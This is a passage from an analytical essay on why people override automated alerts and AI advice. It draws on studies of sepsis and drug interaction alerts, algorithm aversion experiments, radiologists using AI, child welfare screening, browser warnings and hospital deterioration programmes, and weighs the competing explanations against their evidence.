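It is harder to test whether complying leads to better results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, discusses a study of another sepsis warning system. After adjustment for other differences, mortality was 18.7% lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, where patients would do better anyway. They may also respond faster to patients who are obviously very ill, which would make a fast response look less helpful than it is.

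A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing everyone whose flags appeared with everyone whose flags were hidden. If flags affect outcomes only by prompting a particular action, then

benefit of each extra action = improvement in outcomes / increase in the share of people who receive the action

Suppose that showing flags raises the share of patients who get a treatment from 60% to 80%, and deaths fall from 10% to 9%. For every 100 patients, 20 more are treated and one fewer dies, so the treatment prevents about one death per 20 extra patients treated. If deaths don't fall in a large trial despite the extra treatment, the treatment probably does little for those patients. If the flags barely change how many people get treated, as in the American kidney trial, we can't tell from the result whether the treatment works.

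### Whether better design would solve the problem

One objection is that late and redundant flags are design faults. Epic's second version suggests that developers can fix some of them. Developers could also choose a better target. Many models learn to predict when a patient will meet the formal criteria for sepsis, but in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that point. The clinicians may have suspected sepsis sooner in a survey than they would on a busy ward, but a model trained to predict when patients meet the criteria can be accurate and still flag them later than clinicians need.

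How a hospital uses a model also matters. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had benefited from the original model with different workflows. In a randomised study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Ohio, emergency patients received antibiotics faster when alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Flags can also point to a more specific action. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports a trial of more than 5,000 people in which alerts about drugs that could worsen kidney injury led doctors to stop more of those drugs. Outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients.

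These examples show that flags can be useful. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) found that AI-assisted care outperformed usual care in 30 of 39 trials. But better design has limits. An earlier flag usually relies on less evidence, so more of its warnings may be false, which gives people a good reason to discount them. Even a well-designed flag can't lead to effective treatment when none exists.

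Making the objection also means accepting much of this view. If a flag's design makes it useless, urging people to obey it won't help, because the fault to fix is the design rather than their low compliance.

But people also override flags they could use. The Swedish dispatchers sometimes overrode advice they had asked for and could easily have followed, and on average this made their decisions worse.

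## The view that people trust their own judgement too much

None of the first three explanations accounts well for the Swedish dispatchers' overrides. The fourth is that people give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to a machine that is usually right when the two disagree.

At its strongest, the case is simple arithmetic. In a yes-or-no decision, a person who overrides a machine is right whenever the machine is wrong, and wrong whenever it is right. So

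accuracy of final decisions = machine's accuracy + share of cases rightly overridden − share wrongly overridden

Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and a person overrides one in ten of its answers at random. Of every ten overrides, about eight replace a correct answer and two replace a wrong one, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. This person could do better without learning anything new, just by never overriding. (The formula counts all mistakes as equally bad.)

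### Abandoning a better forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would rely on a statistical model that predicted better than they did. In the first experiment, 361 people and the model used the same application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. Depending on their group, participants first saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, 15 of their own, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

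The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own results as well didn't help, although the model had outperformed 83% of the participants who saw both across the five experiments. The pattern was the same when participants ranked American states by airline passengers and made errors almost twice as large as the model's. It also held when they chose between the model and another participant, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

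Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in the human.

Some of this may have been reasonable. The model's forecasts of the students' rankings missed by about 23 percentiles on average, which may have been worse than people expected, and those who saw only the model's results had no feedback on how badly they would do themselves. That justification doesn't apply to participants who saw both the model's results and their own. In one experiment, the drop among those who had seen the model do better was small enough to be due to chance, but a larger repeat of it confirmed the drop.

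However, participants in the first experiment had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts, whereas most people who override a system in practice can decide case by case. A doctor, for example, can heed one alert and dismiss the next.

### When people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds, one pound below the truth) and let them guess again. Half the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and the rest that it was the average guess of other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

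weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Participants also gave more weight to the algorithm when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked researchers who study decision-making to predict the last result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

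The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. People were also less likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgement. In a version of the airline task without past results, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

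Experts relied on advice even less. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 national security professionals, who largely disregarded it whether it came from people or an algorithm. With the algorithm's advice, they forecast political and business events less accurately than members of the public did. They forecast only three events, though, so this is weak evidence about experts' accuracy in general.

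People's preference for a human can reverse when they know the machine is better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments in which patients had seemed to favour human care. The patients preferred the human when the human and the AI had equally good records, but preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. The type of task may also matter. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) list medical decisions and subjective tasks among those where consumers resist algorithms, but Logg's participants favoured the algorithm for predicting attraction, a highly subjective task.

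People who favour an algorithm can still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. Anyone whose own guess was no better than one of those estimates should have adopted the advice almost completely (a weight near 1), but the average weight was 0.34. Participants should have given advice from one randomly chosen person a weight of about 0.5, but they gave it 0.24. They discounted both kinds of advice, which suggests that the main problem was attachment to their own estimates rather than dislike of machines.

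Many people who receive flags at work are experts, have already formed an opinion and regularly see the machine raise false alarms. These experiments suggest that each of these makes people rely on a machine less. But false alarms are also a good reason to discount a machine, so a high override rate among experienced staff isn't evidence of overconfidence unless someone has checked who was right.

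### Radiologists who were usually less accurate than the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) checked this with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability of various abnormalities and said whether each needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

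By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and the best possible combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate, although the clinical history did improve their answers.

The average combined opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI's help when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

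To find out why, the researchers used the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI. In logarithms, the earlier rule for updating odds becomes a sum, and the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each part:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log odds from own reading

If the two sources were independent, the correct weight for each would be 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI gives a prediction that is six times as common among patients with an abnormality as among those without one. Giving both sources full weight would raise the odds to 6 to 4, a 60% chance. With the radiologists' weights, the chance rises only to about 32%.

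Besides giving the AI too little weight, the radiologists wrongly treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose an AI gives a 30% chance of a condition that 10% of patients have. On its own, that prediction is a reason for a radiologist to raise their estimate. But if they have already noticed a shadow, and the AI usually gives 60% to patients with a shadow like that, they should lower their estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will raise it instead.

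Ignoring the overlap pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments. In these cases, the AI's help moved their answers about 4 percentage points further from the specialists' verdict. Combining the evidence perfectly would have moved them 8.5 points closer.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that the first error alone could not have made anyone's decisions worse. A person who gives good evidence too little weight gains less from it than they should, but still moves in the right direction. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, because those who were revising their answers in the wrong direction would revise them further that way.

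The weight of 0.26 may also overstate the first error, since the low weight could partly be a rough allowance for the overlap. When the researchers counted only what the AI's prediction added to the radiologist's own reading, the estimated weight was 0.53. That version fitted the data less well, but its weight was still far below 1.

The AI was an academic model from 2019. The radiologists saw 50 examples of its output before they began, and they might have learned to use it better over months of practice. Results also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved on average. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI help. This is more direct evidence that misplaced confidence matters than a low weight on the AI, which could also come from misunderstanding its predictions.

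### People with AI compared with the better of the two alone

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies to compare people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. In October 2026, they published a second, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. Both report differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be combined.

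| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both, AI helped people, but people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the 2024 result depended mainly on whether the AI or people were better alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, and when people were better, it did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone.

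MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* gives an example of each. In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. By the formula above, wrong overrides must have outnumbered right ones by about four in every 100 reviews. In the other experiment, people alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and an AI alone with 73%, but together they reached 90%.

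The researchers suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. This differs from overconfidence, because even someone with a modest opinion of their own ability will wrongly override the AI if they can't tell which of its advice is wrong. They could avoid this by always following the AI, but only if they knew it was better overall. The meta-analysis therefore shows that people working with a better AI tend to be less accurate than the AI alone, but it doesn't show that trusting themselves too much is the reason.

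*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think the problem was disappearing. The 2026 results don't support that. However, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The pooled results also include measures such as speed and creative quality, which have little to do with overriding a flag.

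Experiments take time to publish and the researchers excluded preprints, so many of the models tested were probably out of date by October 2026. If newer models outperform people at more tasks, the situation where combinations did worst will become more common, and bad overrides will do more harm.

### Child welfare screeners who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence against this view comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave these screeners a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

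A software fault then made the tool calculate some scores from wrong information, such as a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners investigated 66% of all the cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

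Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. These overrides seem to have found children who needed help.

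The screeners took some notice of the tool. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners caught the errors mainly because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had read them wrongly. The result may therefore not hold for other kinds of error. A screener who can see that a family has a long record may notice when the score doesn't reflect it, but may not notice when a correctly calculated score is a poor prediction. Screeners also investigated most of the cases mislabelled as mandatory. The study was not randomised, so the cases with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that affected the decision.

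### What forced compliance would discard

If bad overrides reduce accuracy, an organisation might decide to forbid all overrides. Whether this would help depends on how often the machine is right in the cases people override, which can be very different from its overall accuracy.

Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and staff override it in 20 of the 100. If it is right in 12 of those 20, staff make 76 correct decisions, and forcing them to comply would raise this to 80. An equally accurate machine might be right in only five of the 20, in which case staff make 90 correct decisions and forcing them to comply would lower this to 80. Full compliance would have helped the Swedish dispatchers, but it would have been a bad rule for the many medication alerts that reviewers thought doctors were right to override.

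People can beat a more accurate machine on the cases they override because they have information it lacks. In the radiology experiment, among patients for whom the AI gave similar predictions, radiologists working without it gave higher probabilities to those who had the abnormality. Their readings contained useful information that the AI's predictions had missed. People and machines also make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone, because their errors partly cancelled out.

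Dividing the cases between people and AI is one way to keep this information without relying on people to weigh the AI's advice correctly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray for one common abnormality, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. The AI would decide alone where it was confident. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the X-rays, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

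Forbidding overrides could also make people less willing to use a machine at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the forecasting experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

People may need practice to make good overrides. Allegheny's screeners had learned to assess cases from the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start work after its introduction will be as good at catching its mistakes. If staff had to follow every score, they would have little reason to learn how.

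## What happened when alerts were redesigned

Without forbidding overrides, hospitals and software companies have tried ranking alerts by severity, removing some, making others harder to dismiss and sending alerts to different people. The four explanations differ on which of these changes should work.

If people discount flags sensibly, they should respond more when a larger share of the flags are true. Halving the number of flags without changing that share would not make people more likely to act on each one. Pressure to comply would probably do harm as well as good, because people would also act on flags they had been right to dismiss.

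If volume and repetition wear down people's attention, halving the number of one kind of flag should improve responses to it, even if the share of true flags doesn't change. Responses to other kinds of flag should improve too, since people would have more attention left for them.

If many correct flags are useless to the people who receive them, sending fewer or more accurate flags should do little to improve outcomes. Flags might help more if they came earlier, included a suitable action, or went to someone who is free to act.

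If people trust their own judgement too much, they need to weigh the machine's advice better. Until they do, making overrides harder should improve their decisions, provided the machine is usually right in the cases they override.

Most redesigns change several things at once. Removing the least useful alerts of one kind, for example, reduces the number of alerts and raises the share worth heeding. If people then respond better to the remaining alerts of that kind, they could be less fatigued or less inclined to discount them. Responses to other kinds of alerts are a cleaner test of fatigue, because those alerts are as accurate as before but people are interrupted less often overall.

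### Ranking alerts by severity

Many prescribing systems show every drug interaction alert the same way, whether the combination is very dangerous or merely worth watching. A ranked system makes severe alerts look different or makes them harder to dismiss, so the doctor can tell how harmful it could be to miss one.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two American teaching hospitals. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one ranked the alerts by severity.

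| Drug interaction alerts | Accepted where alerts were ranked | Accepted where they were not |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure is weak evidence about doctors' judgement because the ranked system used hard stops for the most severe alerts, which blocked the prescription and forced doctors to comply. The difference for moderately severe alerts is more informative, but the two hospitals could have differed in their staff, patients or other software features.

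Doctors at the hospital without ranking accepted 34% of the most severe alerts, over three times their overall rate, even though the display did not set these alerts apart. They must have been reading at least some alerts and judging them by their content. This fits discounting better than it fits habitual dismissal. But the doctors still overrode two-thirds of the most severe alerts, and it is hard to believe all those overrides were wise.

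Wider evidence on ranking is less encouraging. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on the design of medication alerts and found no sign that ranking alerts made prescribers accept more of them. The review left out hard stops to study how doctors respond when free to choose. Its comparison of designs used only 22 studies, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Swedish dispatchers also followed the software's advice almost equally often whether it was marked as high or low confidence.

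The way researchers measure acceptance can affect the reported rate as much as the alert's design does. Some count clicks on a button inside the alert, while others check the patient's record to see whether the doctor changed the prescription, then or later. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that did both. Acceptance was 26% by clicks and 41% by records in one study, 40% and 66% in another, and 18% and 47% in the third. Comparing a new alert measured one way with an old alert measured the other way could make a useless redesign look successful or hide a real improvement.

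### Removing low-value alerts

The most common advice about alert fatigue is to remove alerts that rarely matter. PSNet lists this among its suggested remedies, but notes that there is no consensus on the best approach. According to a 2016 commentary it cites, software developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared liability if a patient came to harm without a warning.

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off all drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of prescriptions and other medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

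Several alerts could appear together in one window, making it hard to tell which one had led a prescriber to cancel an order. The researchers therefore looked separately at orders that triggered exactly one alert.

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
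| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Earlier adverse reaction | 23 of 104 (22.1%) | 56 of 208 (26.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but prescribers' behaviour may not have changed. The figures from before January 2014 combine severe and intermediate alerts, and the researchers could not separate them. Suppose that 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe, and that prescribers accepted 3.9% of these and 1.5% of the other 14,756. They would have accepted about 175 severe alerts and 223 intermediate ones, which adds up to the 398 in the table. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the average to 3.9% even if prescribers treated severe alerts as before. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare severe alerts alone.

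The other kinds of alert are a better test of fatigue. Prescribers had far fewer interruptions, so they should have had more attention for alerts about duplicates and allergies. Yet they accepted the same share of duplicate alerts and a slightly smaller share of allergy alerts. They accepted a larger share of adverse reaction alerts, but that rise could easily be chance.

This is evidence, although not conclusive, against the idea that prescribers ignored alerts because of their total number. About one order in six still triggered an alert, and five months may be too short to undo a habit built up over a decade. Prescribers may also have been right to override duplicate alerts. The software raised one whenever someone reordered a drug the patient had received in the past 24 hours, including drugs that staff commonly reorder several times a day, and a fully attentive doctor would have kept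 dismissing the alerts for those drugs.

Earlier attempts to redesign alerts had mixed results at best. The Baltimore paper cites two studies in which hospitals reduced the number of alerts, but staff accepted the same share as before.

Removing alerts can be worthwhile even if people respond no better to the rest. At Bayview, roughly 23,000 fewer orders triggered an interruption over the five months. But some of the removed alerts might have prevented harm, and the researchers did not measure what happened to patients. Hussain and colleagues mention an extreme example from aviation, a 1997 plane crash that investigators linked to alarm fatigue. Air traffic controllers had disabled an alarm for low-flying aircraft because it went off falsely so often.

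### Making alerts harder to ignore

An alert can also interrupt people's work instead of waiting for them to notice it. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 study, tested this for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. The researchers first had the software record when the alert would have appeared, without showing it to anyone. After they turned the alert on, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Prescribers typically spent seven seconds on the alert.

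The researchers did not randomise patients, so something else could have improved prescribing. To check, they tracked supportive care for sinusitis, which they did not expect the alert to affect. Its use rose only from 66% to 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. A general improvement in care is therefore unlikely to explain the much larger change in antibiotic prescribing.

This alert also had more room to improve decisions than the one in Copenhagen. During the silent period, 93% of patients did not receive the best treatment, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers missed only 9.5% of the flagged cardiac arrests when the alerts were hidden. The doctor could also act on the alert immediately by choosing a different prescription.

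Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much more forceful design in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The alert concerned the combination of warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university health system where he worked, Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers have shown to matter, so there was unusually good reason to heed the alert.

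The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either a new alert or the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The new alert was "nearly" a hard stop. It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

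Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the new design and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual practice. The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because a pharmacist who phoned after 15 minutes could have prevented the combination, but the change would not have counted. Still, the gap is so large that the limit is unlikely to explain all of it.

The ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because the new alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two were waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine says that none of the patients came to harm. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that denying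 it to the comparison group would be unethical.

We can weigh the alert's benefit against the four delays by estimating how many decisions it changed. At the usual practice's rate of 13.5%, clinicians would have responded as desired to about 26 of the 194 alerts. They did so for 111, about 85 more, so there was one delay for about every 21 extra changes. If one in ten of those 85 changes prevented serious bleeding, the alert would have prevented eight or nine bleeds, which would probably outweigh four delays. If only one in 100 did, it would probably have prevented one bleed or none. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

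The result fits part of the view that people trust themselves too much. Clinicians who had to certify that both drugs were necessary often decided not to prescribe them together, so many of the usual overrides cannot have reflected a firm belief that the patient needed both. But an inconvenient procedure also discourages clinicians who have good reasons to override the alert, such as those treating the patients with HIV who need both drugs. Forcing clinicians to certify increases compliance whether or not the alert is right for the patient, which is the harm the discounting view predicts.

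### Browser warnings and default choices

Web browsers have provided far larger samples than any hospital. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Warnings about malware (harmful software) or phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords) were almost always correct. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm that a connection was private. This could mean that an attacker was intercepting the connection, but often the website's owner had misconfigured the site.

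| Share of warnings that users overrode | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (connection may not be private) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In both browsers, people overrode the least reliable kind of warning most often, as we would expect if they sensibly discount unreliable warnings. The malware and phishing figures also show that ordinary users will usually heed a warning that is nearly always right. Laboratory studies had suggested that people heed warnings much less often, partly because some participants felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

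Chrome users overrode SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, a difference that discounting doesn't easily explain. One possible reason is that Firefox remembered by default when a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits a second one nine times. The same behavior would produce an override rate of 50% in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90% in Chrome (nine of ten).

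The repetition might also have tired Chrome's users. They dealt with about half of the most common type of SSL warning within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 seconds for two rarer types. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue. However, the rarest type appears when a site's security certificate has expired, often on a site that previously worked normally. Users may have taken longer over it because it surprised them, even if they weren't tired of the other warnings.

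In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) then redesigned Chrome's warning. They replaced the technical language with short, plain sentences, made the safe choice a bright blue button, and hid the link for continuing to the site behind the word "Advanced". To find out which change mattered, they randomly assigned users of test versions of Chrome to different combinations of these changes.

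With the old wording and layout, 30.9% of users heeded the warning. The new wording alone raised this to 32.1%, and the new wording and layout together raised it to 58.3%. A version with a yellow background, which the researchers had expected to attract more attention, did slightly worse, at 53.3%.

The new wording improved understanding somewhat but barely affected behaviour. A survey asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: a hacker might read the email, or the computer might get malware. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with the old wording to 49.2% with the new, about what guessing would produce. The large change in behaviour came from the layout, which gave people no further explanation.

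After Google released the new design to everyone, the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty doesn't seem to explain the result. Most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month, so constant interruption is also unlikely to explain the earlier overrides.

None of the four explanations predicts such a large effect from layout alone. The warnings were as accurate as before, they appeared for the same reasons, and people knew little more about the danger. Many users apparently had no settled opinion about the warning and took whichever option looked normal or was easiest to find. These users seem neither to have carefully discounted the warning nor to have been overconfident in their own judgement.

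The researchers could not tell which warnings reflected real attacks, so they could not determine whether the extra compliance did any good. If most warnings came from badly configured websites, most of the extra people who turned back had been in no danger. The default may still have been a sensible choice, because turning back from a website is usually a minor inconvenience. Defaults are riskier where a needless action can cause harm.

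Making a recommended action the default does not ensure that people complete it, as a medical example shows. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study, examined an alert recommending drugs for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The recommended order was already ticked, so doctors could accept it without selecting anything. They still overrode more than half of the alerts, and when they did place the ticked order, they went on to sign it only about a third of the time.

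At least one doctor seems not to have reconsidered enough. A patient noticed a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken, and the doctor replied that the order might have come from a misunderstanding. The researchers found eight discontinued orders that doctors had labelled as errors, and patients had reported four of them.

Doctors who overrode this alert most often gave as their reason that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the record or talk to the patient. The researchers took these reasons as signs that doctors had read the advice and had good reasons to wait. That may be right, but in a study of medication alerts cited by Hussain and colleagues, researchers found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where prescribers had said they would monitor the patient.

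### Sending alerts to someone who can act

Some alerts fail because they reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong moment, and making them more forceful would only waste more time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a 2025 project, found several in one hospital software system. One alert reminded hospital staff to check which medicines a new patient took at home, but it also appeared to outpatient staff who opened the record. Another asked nurses to consider a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. This alert also gave nurses no way to act from within it.

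In the review by Hussain and colleagues, changing who receives the alert was the only alternative to ordinary pop-ups that seemed to raise acceptance. In four of the studies they compared, alerts about matters such as antibiotics or kidney function went to pharmacists, who could then advise the prescriber. The reviewers suggest that pharmacists may deliver advice more tactfully, take work off the prescriber and judge relevance better than software. Pharmacists who drop irrelevant alerts also raise the share worth heeding among those that reach the doctor, so acceptance would also be expected to rise if doctors sensibly discount alerts because many are irrelevant.

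The largest test of this idea comes from Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 hospitals in northern California. Its software estimates the risk that each ward patient will, within 12 hours, die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the programme at 19 of them. The software flagged patients whose risk was at least 8%. At that threshold, it identified about half of the patients who deteriorated and produced one new flag a day for every 35 patients.

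Kaiser hid these flags from ward staff to avoid alert fatigue. Specially trained nurses working remotely received them instead and reviewed the patient's record. They then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who had no regular patients and could go and assess the flagged patient. That nurse called the patient's doctor, who could start urgent treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. The remote nurses kept following the case to make sure staff completed the agreed steps.

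Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days where the programme was running, compared with 20.4% where it had not yet started. After adjustment for age, illness and changes over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Patients also had shorter stays and were less likely to enter intensive care. Escobar and colleagues estimated that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year.

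This result is far better than those of the randomised trials of alerts for kidney injury or babies' heart rates, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals in turn between August 2016 and January 2019. It chose the order of the first three at random and the order of the other 16 for practical reasons. The researchers retrospectively calculated scores for patients at hospitals that had not yet started, to compare patients who would have been flagged with patients who were.

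Hospitals might have been improving for other reasons, and the researchers say they cannot rule out a broad change in institutional culture. But mortality hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). A general improvement should have helped them too, unless it mainly benefited the sickest patients. This also suggests that staff did not neglect other patients to attend to the flagged ones.

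More seriously, the researchers could not find what staff did differently. They saw no clinically important change in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments patients received or what patients had decided about resuscitation. Staff may have given the same treatments sooner, but the researchers could not identify exactly when staff acted after an alert. Without evidence that care changed, it is harder to be confident that the programme caused the fall in deaths.

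Escobar and colleagues contrast their programme with another study, in which an automated early warning score went directly to ward nurses. The nurses largely ignored it, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed. Kaiser's remote nurses may explain its better results, but Kaiser also used a different model, had rapid-response nurses available day and night, and checked that staff followed through. An earlier randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid-response team and found shorter stays but no change in deaths. That trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a reduction in deaths.

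The Kaiser results fit the view that flags are more useful when they go to someone with the time and authority to act. They also fit the fatigue view, because ward staff no longer saw raw alerts, and the discounting view, because a call from a colleague who has read the record is more credible than a score. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly sending some flags to remote nurses and others straight to the ward, with the same rapid-response staff available to both.

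### Test cases in airport baggage screening

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs. Real threats almost never appear, which makes each one easier to miss. Airports also cannot tell from a screener's ordinary work how many threats they would miss, so airports use test cases to check whether screeners are still paying attention.

Threat image projection addresses both problems. Software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener decides what to do without knowing it is a test. The system immediately tells the screener whether they caught the threat, and records the result. *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?* explains that many countries require airports to use such systems. Airports also use them to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

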